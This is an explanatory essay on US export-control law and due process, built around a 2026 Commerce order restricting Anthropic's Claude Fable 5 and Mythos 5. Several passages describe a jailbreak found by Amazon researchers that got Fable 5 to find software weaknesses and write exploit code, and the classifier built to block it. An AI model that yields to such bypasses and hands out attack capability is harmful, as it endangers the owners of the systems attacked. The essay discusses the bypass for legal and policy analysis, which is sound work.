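# Due process and the right to contest when governments restrict individual AI models

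## What does it mean for a government to control a particular AI model?

A government controls an AI model when it uses legal power to decide who may hold, run or use it. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set during training on large amounts of data. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to the strongest models over the internet. Most AI law sets duties for whole categories, such as every model above a certain size or every system put to a certain use. Restrictions on a single named model are newer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described this in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) as the first use of export controls to limit access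 to an AI model.

### How an export control works

An export control is a legal limit on sending something out of a country. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury runs sanctions, and Commerce handles "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a report for Congress, traces the modern system to 1940, when Congress let the President restrict exports of military equipment. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now administers the dual-use controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its detailed rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

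Whether an exporter needs permission depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS publishes a control list, divided into categories 0 to 9, that gives each item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a description and a reason for control. Most products are not on the list, but nearly everything of American origin is still "subject to the EAR". *Part 734*, the portion of the EAR on scope, explains that this phrase means BIS has jurisdiction over an item, and does not by itself create a duty to get a licence. A company can ordinarily ship an unlisted pump without asking anyone, but this jurisdiction lets BIS refuse a licence for the same pump if it is going to a foreign army or a known weapons proliferator.

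A licence is permission for a stated transaction. The exporter applies, and BIS may consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which must settle any disagreement within 90 days unless it goes to the President. According to Fergusson and colleagues, when BIS refuses a licence it must give the legal basis and say what changes would let it reconsider, and the exporter can appeal. One possible ground of appeal is foreign availability. If buyers can readily get a comparable item from a non-American source, the control doesn't keep it from them and only loses American firms business, a problem Congress has worried about since 1969.

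As of 2021, each criminal violation of export controls carried up to $1 million in fines and 20 years in prison, and each civil violation up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. A company that thinks a control is unlawful therefore has strong reason to obey it first and contest it later.

The EAR define an export to include any "transmission" out of the United States, so emailing a controlled design abroad counts just as posting it would. They also cover "technology", roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A person can "release" technology by talking about it, writing it down, or letting a foreigner inspect an item closely enough to learn it. A release to a foreigner inside the United States is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that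 person's home country. An engineer in Ohio who explains a controlled manufacturing process to an Indian colleague has, for legal purposes, exported it to India, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export licences, about 4 per cent of all the licences it reviewed.

The EAR have limits, some of which matter for AI. They exclude published information and software, the results of ordinary academic research, and many kinds of printed matter, including sheet music and children's picture books. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exemption for published software with First Amendment values of free access to information. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which machines run.

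### Weights, remote access and outputs

The object of a government control is less clear for an AI model than for a machine tool. The control might apply to the model's weights, to remote use of the model, or to its outputs, and each choice restricts different people.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who obtains the file, whether by theft or export, can run a private copy of the model with its full capabilities if they have enough computing power. Rozenshtein regards weights as the cleanest fit for export control. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added the unpublished weights of certain advanced models to the control list, but BIS never enforced that rule and removed it in November 2026. Such a control would stop a developer from sending the file abroad without a licence and would keep foreign employees away from the weights.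 Ordinary customers would notice nothing, because the weights stay on the developer's servers when they use the model. Rozenshtein warns that the foreign researchers shut out might be the people best able to fix whatever had alarmed the government.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users can then remove the developer's safeguards, as Tech Brew pointed out when the White House left such models out of a 2026 testing framework. Once thousands of people have copies, an order to the developer cannot retrieve them, so a control on weights has to come before publication to do much good.

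With remote access, a customer sends a question over the internet, the model runs on the developer's machines, and an answer comes back. It is hard to say whether the developer has exported anything in that exchange, but BIS's older answers about cloud computing lean towards no. BIS (2009) concluded in an advisory opinion that a company selling computing capacity over the internet ships the customer no goods, software or technology, that the service therefore falls outside the EAR, and that the company need not ask about customers' nationality. The provider does need a licence, however, if it knows the service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS extended this reasoning to customers who use software on a remote server without downloading it. It found "no export of software", though technology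 might be exported in the process.

Neither opinion concerned an AI model that can write working attack code, and an advisory opinion on grid computing is weak support for any confident claim about 2026. But BIS still did not consider providing cloud services an export when the House of Representatives passed a bill on the subject on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would amend ECRA to cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Supporters see a gap in the present law, which FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) called "a dangerous loophole"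 in late June 2026, when the bill had still not been enacted. Companies have the opposite concern. Mayer Brown (2026) warned clients that if BIS can already regulate remote access, its authority could extend to a wide range of dealings with foreigners that dual-use controls have historically not covered.

Outputs are the text, code or images that a model produces. If a model gives a foreign user instructions for building a controlled piece of attack software, those instructions might be technology, because the user needs them to develop a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks the definition "arguably sweeps in" some outputs. A control on outputs would be much narrower than a ban on access, because the developer could keep serving foreign customers as long as its filters blocked the dangerous answers. The dispute would then be a factual one about how well the filters work and how easily a user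 can get around them with a cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak.

A restriction on weights affects a developer's foreign staff, a restriction on outputs affects people who ask for particular dangerous things, and a restriction on access affects every foreign customer and can affect domestic customers too. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for Americans as well.

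### A rule for a class and an order for one company

A general rule applies to everyone in the class it describes, including companies that do not yet exist. One example is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, issued in November 2026, which covers remote use of chips rather than models. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units on a standard measure of chip performance, added up across linked sites. A data-centre operator can work out from its chip count and customer list whether its data centre meets the rule's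 criteria. Its competitors face the same rule, so the operator and its competitors can object to it together.

In June 2026, BIS used an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. BIS can send such a letter confidentially and with immediate effect. This one imposed the requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in Harvard Law Review. That phrase names specific models and gives no general criteria, so a rival can't tell from it whether its own model is at risk.

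There is still a good case for orders that target a single model. When one model has a fault, a rule broad enough to cover it may also burden dozens of harmless models. Some of the evidence may be secret, and officials may understand a particular danger well before they can define the general class it belongs to. But such an order leaves one company to bear the burden without natural allies, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government would treat a similar product the same way. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans in June to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

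A rule whose threshold only one product meets is in effect an order against that product. A letter to one company has much of the fairness of a rule if it applies a published standard.

### The legal vocabulary

American law has several ways of disciplining officials, and they test different things.

Federal agencies usually make rules through notice and comment. To require a new crash test for bicycle helmets, for example, an agency would publish a draft, take comments from manufacturers and cyclists, and answer the important objections when it issues the final rule. Sometimes an agency puts a rule into effect before taking comments. BIS's chip rule of 19 November 2026 took effect the day it was published, and comments stay open for 60 days afterwards.

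The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), passed in 1946, is the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review those decisions. It established the notice and comment process. If an agency wrongly refused a farmer a crop payment, she would ordinarily sue under the APA. Congress can exempt programmes from the Act, and has exempted much of export control.

Arbitrary-and-capricious review is the APA's test of an agency's reasoning. The court asks whether the agency looked at the relevant facts and gave an explanation that fits them, not whether the court would have made the same choice. If the Park Service closes a trail because of falling rocks, but its own survey found the rocks on a different trail, the closure fails this test.

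In an ultra vires claim (Latin for "beyond the powers"), the challenger argues that the government lacked the authority to act. A parking officer may write tickets, but she cannot order a bakery to close, even if she has good reasons and listens to the baker's objections. Mayer Brown reported that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued over the June letter, arguing in part that it exceeds what the statute allows.

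Due process is the constitutional guarantee that government will not take a person's "life, liberty, or property" without fair procedure. Its core requirements are notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them before someone impartial. A city that wants to revoke a restaurant's licence over its record-keeping would normally hear the owner first, but if an inspector finds the kitchen serving contaminated meat, the city can close the restaurant immediately and hear the owner afterwards. The timing of the hearing is therefore flexible, and much of the dispute over AI models is about how flexible it is.

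### Speed and error

The argument for letting officials act immediately is that a dangerous capability can spread faster than ordinary procedures can respond. A jailbreak posted online is available to every user of the model by the next morning, and copied weights can't be recalled. A 60-day comment period or a 90-day licence review gives no protection against this, and the harm may already have happened by the time a court sets a briefing schedule.

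But an official who acts within hours relies on what she has been told by then. After the June letter, a group of security experts wrote to Commerce asking it to lift the controls. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they did not deny that the models could find software vulnerabilities and produce working exploits, but argued that other models could too and that the restriction left defenders worse off. If they were right, Commerce had repeated the mistake that the foreign-availability test exists to catch, although some of the substitutes were American.

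The other worry is favouritism, which can occur even when officials understand the technology correctly. A government that can switch off a company's main product could use that power to punish a critic or help a competitor, and a confidential letter with few stated reasons looks much the same to outsiders whatever the motive. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should be able to block a model that presents "unacceptable risks", with outside assessment of the risk and protection against political favouritism or arbitrary decisions. So at least one leading developer accepts that governments should be able to stop a model, but disagrees about the conditions.

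A government that wrongly leaves a model running may face harm that nobody can undo, whereas one that wrongly stops a model can let it run again, though the provider will have lost revenue and customers. This difference favours acting first, but only if someone can get a mistaken restriction corrected. That requires a stated reason to argue against and an official or court obliged to listen.

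## What happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and Commerce restricted both three days later. Both run on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which lets trusted organisations find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Someone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would in effect be using Mythos 5, so officials took a reported gap in those safeguards seriously.

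### Before the letter

Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration had approved it. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites the Washington Post for these details. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic ended the firm's access. The White House says it first threatened export controls over this episode, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company acted without any such threat (*They screwed us*, 2026).

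The government knew that Fable 5 was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company gave notice several times and nobody objected. By 15 June, a person close to the company had made a stronger claim to Reuters, that the government had helped test the model and approved its release (Freifeld, 2026). Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. In contrast, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites several sources who said officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the 2 June executive order on AI, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and government before new models come out.

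On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy had first mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials there sent him to Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he also told Bessent that he worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

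The bypass was a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a weakness.

### Friday 12 June

Administration officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model, one of them told Axios. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at about 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic kept the models running and argued that the bypass was simple and that people could get the same results from other models. At President Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei to say that a letter imposing export controls was on its way.

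According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

The 90-minute deadline came from the telephone call and had run out almost three hours before the letter arrived. Commerce gave Anthropic no time to comply after written notice; Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's note for companies' in-house lawyers, wrongly ties the deadline to the letter, which would mean that Anthropic had a short time to comply after receiving it.

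The letter was a requirement to ask permission, and read literally it let Anthropic go on serving Americans, but Commerce used it as an order to stop. When Amodei realised that the models would have to come offline and called Lutnick back that night, Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the Wall Street Journal's version, in which Lutnick answers, "That's the point." Because an official on the government's side confirmed the exchange, it is one of the better-established facts of the affair.

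### What Lutnick wrote, and what he left out

Lutnick told Anthropic that it must apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement extended to foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices. It would last "until further notice", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. These details come from News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

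He also explained that Anthropic would apply through BIS's ordinary online portal and mention the letter in a box for additional information, according to Cyber Security News. This was a weak remedy for a product that, by Anthropic's count, had hundreds of millions of users.

Lutnick's letter gave one reason for the restrictions, and it restated the test in a rule he relied on. Freifeld, who saw a copy, reported that he had warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal provisions he used as a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies and an EAR rule that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. He gave no facts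 to show that the models met that test and, as Harvard Law Review noted, did not explain which military-intelligence uses they made possible. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, could therefore fairly report that it contained no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood from conversations with officials that the order was about a jailbreak. On the evening of 12 June, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. Anthropic had also read a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

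Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the Commerce Department's letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to, according to S&P Global (2026). Bloomberg published the full text on 16 June. Two days later, four House members from both parties wrote to ask for the legal authority and technical evaluations behind the letter, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office.

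### Who lost access

Everyone lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Its other models stayed available. The order changed little for users inside China, where Anthropic already blocked access, so it mostly affected Americans and people in allied countries.

The order affected Anthropic's own staff immediately, because many of its foreign-born workers need the models for their jobs. Anthropic presumably knows which of its employees are foreign nationals, so it could have applied the order to them as written even if it had found a way to keep American customers online.

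The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies, but the administration refused. An official quoted by thezvi called exempting another country "completely illogical". The refusal meant that Commerce also shut out the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and was one of the few independent organisations with experience of attacking them. The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

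Glasswing partners also lost Mythos 5, which they had been using for defence. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5, the version Anthropic had released to the public. One could argue that the government had to restrict both because they share an underlying model, though Lutnick did not explain this.

### The dispute over the facts

The government's fullest public account came on 13 June in an X post by David Sacks, who had been the administration's AI czar and now helps lead the President's council of science advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails between the consumer model and the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused.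 According to Sacks, the government then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. He found Anthropic's conduct strange because the company had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

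Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, previously known weaknesses. In a later, more detailed comparison, it found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer.

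Anthropic judged the bypass by what it produced, while Sacks was thinking about the model behind the guardrails. He considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition. His view has some merit, because a modest result from one demonstration doesn't establish the most an attacker could do with the same technique, and an administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic replied that the technique had only reached a safety margin of probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution, and had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

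The evidence about the demonstration itself favours Anthropic, whose comparison names models that other people can test. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, although Anthropic had shown her the report. More than 80 security experts asked Commerce to lift the controls. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but Axios reported no results from them.

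Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic refused to fix anything. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's position at the outset was "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused a fix, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic clearly declined to withdraw the model in that time. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about the finding, which slightly weakens its complaint about missing details, though it may still not have known which threat the government had in mind. The replacement safeguard that eventually satisfied officials took more than two weeks, so withdrawal was probably the only feasible part of an offer to "fix or withdraw" within 90 minutes. The sides also disagreed on whether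 Amodei had been reachable. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while the source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The government may also have had a motive it did not raise with Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not brought up Chinese access when they discussed the Fable jailbreak. Lutnick's stated reason, diversion to foreign military intelligence, fits a suspicion about China better than it fits a flaw in a consumer product's safeguards. Anthropic could not answer a concern about who its customers were by defending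 those safeguards. Sacks denied that the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic had played a part.

### The talks and the June 26 letter

Commerce held no formal hearing, but Anthropic had extensive access to officials after the models went down. On Saturday 13 June, Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, held calls with Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, its policy chief, according to Quartz (2026). Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met officials at Commerce on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place.

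According to a US official's account in Axios, Anthropic's engineers then wanted to prove that they had already resolved the problem and were only fine-tuning. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, and the NSA told them the changes were not good enough. Anthropic made further changes, and the agency heads gradually signed off. In effect, Anthropic had a chance to answer the government's case with technical evidence, and it succeeded. But the officials who judged the fixes worked for the government that had imposed the restriction. Customers were not included in the talks, and one of them sued on 23 June.

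Lutnick sent his next letter to Brown on the afternoon of Friday 26 June, 14 days after the first. Mayer Brown gives the gap as one week, but Fortune (2026) correctly gives two. The letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only, and only for organisations listed in an "Annex A", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of American institutions at more than 100, including both companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about knowing who the users were.

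Lutnick gave somewhat more explanation this time. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress", that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks", and that he had determined "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but he did not describe the safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request.

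### Withdrawal and return

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, in a third letter, again to Brown. According to Spencer Fane, the letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them on its own initiative, help officials develop protocols and standards for its present and later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane criticises the letter for setting no criteria for reimposing the controls and for not promising notice, a hearing or an appeal if that happens. The criticism fits the passage the firm quotes, since "circumstances change" could cover nearly anything.

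Anthropic said in a post that day that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. As a result, Fable 5 would more often refuse harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic added that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately reports CAISI's view of the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the emergency of 12 June. But the official's account of rejected fixes suggests otherwise, and the only source here for CAISI's assessment is Anthropic.

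Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to work alongside its testers and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. No such standard existed in June, so Anthropic and Commerce could not argue over whether the Amazon finding crossed an agreed threshold.

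Users got Fable 5 back on Wednesday 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days and the shutdown had run into a nineteenth day, although the title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives a shorter figure. Mythos 5 was no longer subject to a licence requirement, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when Glasswing's wider group of domestic and international partners would get it.

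| Step | When (2026, Eastern time) | To whom | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral demand | 12 June, about 1 pm | Anthropic | 90 minutes to take the models down; a "national security threat" with no details, according to Anthropic's side |
| Written notice | 12 June, 5:21 pm | Amodei | A licence requirement with immediate effect, a warning of penalties and instructions for applying |
| Written reasons | Same letter | Amodei | Two legal provisions and a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; no supporting facts |
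| Evidence | By the evening of 12 June | Anthropic | A verbal account of one bypass |
| Hearing before the order | None | – | Telephone calls only |
| Interagency review | None | – | Kessler later said the law did not require it |
| Notice to customers | Evening of 12 June | Users | Anthropic's public statement; nothing from Commerce |
| Public explanation | 13 June | The public | Sacks's post on X |
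| Talks after the order | From 13 June; at Commerce on 15 June | Brown, Heck and technical staff | A chance to present fixes, which CAISI and the NSA at first rejected |
| Partial exemption | 26 June, afternoon | Brown | Mythos 5 for listed organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, on terms Lutnick could change |
| Withdrawal | 30 June | Brown | An end to the controls on both models, with three commitments and a right to reimpose |

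## By what routes can the US Commerce Department restrict a model?

Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by writing to one company, but the EAR gave it other ways to do much the same thing. BIS can put a product on the control list through an ordinary rule, a faster rule, or a temporary category meant for new technology. It can also restrict who may receive an unlisted product or what they may use it for. The routes differ most in how many agencies must agree, whether outsiders can read the reasons, and whether the restriction expires automatically.

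### Adding a model to the control list

The slowest route is a proposed rule, which goes through notice and comment. BIS publishes the draft in the Federal Register. A rule for an AI model would create a new ECCN, describe the models it covers (perhaps by capability or by the computing used in training) and state which destinations exporters need a licence for. Other agencies also ordinarily review changes to the EAR. Nobody has to comply until BIS publishes the final version. The control then has no end date, and BIS needs another rule to remove it.

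Rulemaking can take months even for a fairly technical change. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created a temporary control category about nine months after the agency proposed it in July 2011. The draft allowed at most two one-year extensions of a temporary control, while the final version lets the head of BIS approve more.

BIS can issue a rule without proposing it first, because ECRA exempts its rules from the APA's notice-and-comment requirement. It then issues an interim final rule, which has full legal force from its effective date even if BIS has not yet answered any comments. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) was a rule of this kind, and dealt with exports to foreign military-intelligence services and with Americans who help them. BIS published it on 15 January 2021, took comments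 until 1 March and put it into force on 16 March. In July 2024, BIS instead published a proposal to revise controls in the same area, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). The subject was much the same both times, so whether to propose the rule first was a policy choice.

An exporter who objects to an interim final rule may have to comply with it for some time. BIS released its first big package of controls on advanced chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022, and answered comments on the chip controls in another interim final rule in October 2023.

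### The temporary category for new technology

The control list has a holding category, 0Y521, for items that BIS wants to control before it has worked out where they belong. The Y stands for a letter from A to E, with software under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. According to the licensing rules in BIS's *Control Policy*, an item qualifies if nothing else on the list covers it and Commerce, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, finds that it gives "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage" or that foreign policy calls for control.

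Unlike the other routes, this one has a time limit. After one year the item drops to EAR99, the label for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list, unless BIS has given it a permanent ECCN or extended the temporary one. BIS can grant two one-year extensions, but only if the United States has asked the relevant international group to adopt the control too. For most dual-use technology that group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member countries coordinate their export controls. To extend the temporary ECCN beyond three years, the under secretary who runs BIS must find that the extension serves national security or foreign policy, and BIS must publish that finding.

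BIS has already used the category for AI software. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to send certain image-analysis programs anywhere except Canada. These programs train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model often used to recognise things in pictures, to find objects such as vehicles and houses in images of the ground. The control applied only to programs with all four functions listed in the entry, so a software company could check whether its product was covered.

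The United States proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the group did not meet because of the pandemic. BIS gave this reason when it first extended the control, in *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021), and it extended the control again in January 2022. As of June 2026, the published list, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still showed an expiry date of 6 January 2023. Unless BIS moved the software to another ECCN, the control has lapsed.

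An entry in this category can also be very narrow. BIS may identify an item by model number or by a broader description that does not name a company, and in 2015 it listed the "XBS Epoxy system", a material for hiding components from X-rays. In principle, then, BIS could have published an entry for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Defense and State would have had to agree, rivals could have read the entry, and it would have expired within a year unless BIS acted. BIS would also have judged licence applications case by case, asking whether the export could upset a region's military balance, whereas applications under the provision that Lutnick cited start with a presumption of denial.

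Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use the category more broadly, by publishing a threshold for all developers once officials know which technical features worry them. One difficulty was that until November the control list still had an entry for the weights of advanced models, so those weights probably did not count as unlisted. A remaining difficulty is that listing a model does not settle whether a customer who uses it over the internet has received an export. A listing might therefore stop Anthropic from sending its weights abroad without affecting foreign subscribers.

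### Restricting uses and customers

Part 744 of the EAR bases licence requirements on an item's use and user rather than its classification. It requires a licence for exports to certain uses and users, including nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Many of these rules cover every item subject to the EAR, even unlisted ones. They apply when the exporter knows the item is going to such a use or user, so the exporter is the first to judge whether a licence is needed. If a developer found that Russia's military-intelligence agency, the GRU, wanted to buy a copy of its model, it would need a licence even if BIS did not know the model existed.

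These rules are public and permanent, and BIS explains them when it issues or amends them. Their weakness is that they depend on the exporter's knowledge. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to sign up under its own name, and the developer may have no way to identify it.

The Entity List publicly names foreign parties that exporters must not supply without a licence, and each entry specifies which items the requirement covers. To list a party, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the party has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

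An interagency End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list, following the procedures in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury take part. Any member agency can propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless every member agrees to wait. Adding a party takes a majority vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board above that, and finally to the President. The committee must specify which part of the EAR justifies the listing, and BIS then publishes the entry.

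Getting off the list is harder, because removal requires a unanimous vote. If Commerce, State and Energy all want to remove a company and Defense does not, the company stays on the list unless an appeal to a higher level succeeds. Only member agencies, not the company, can make that appeal.

BIS (2008) amended the EAR to give listed companies the right to ask for removal. The company sends a written request with its reasons to the committee's chair, and the members vote under the same time limits. BIS must then tell the company the decision and that it is final, but the procedures do not require it to give reasons. The company cannot use BIS's ordinary appeals process. The committee also reviews the whole list every year and may remove a company that has not asked, but the company has no say in that review.

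Because the list restricts customers, it is a reasonable way to stop one suspicious buyer but a poor way to stop a model. If officials had been able to support their suspicions about the South Korean telecommunications firm with access to Mythos, they could have proposed listing that firm without restricting anyone else's access. Here too, though, the requirement may not cover remote use. Listing a foreign AI developer would make it harder for the developer to buy American chips and software, but it would not stop Americans from using the developer's models.

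### Telling one company

Is-informed letters derive from the part 744 rules. BIS may know something about a transaction that the exporter does not, and it uses the letter to warn of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in a forbidden use. In its 2021 rule, BIS traced this power to ECRA, which lets the Secretary of Commerce tell people of a licence requirement individually or by changing the regulations. If goods are already on their way when the notice arrives, the exporter must stop the shipment until it has a licence.

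Part 744 provides for letters about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and also about military uses, military intelligence, supercomputers, chip factories, and front companies for parties on the Entity List. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the power more narrowly, as one over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction.

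Most of these provisions set formal requirements for giving notice. Under section 744.23, the rule on supercomputer and semiconductor end uses, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration at BIS may give individual notice or direct someone else to give it. If the notice is oral, a written notice signed by that official or a designee must follow within two working days. BIS's rule on military end uses has the same requirement for written confirmation. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, already had these requirements in its nuclear rules in 2001.

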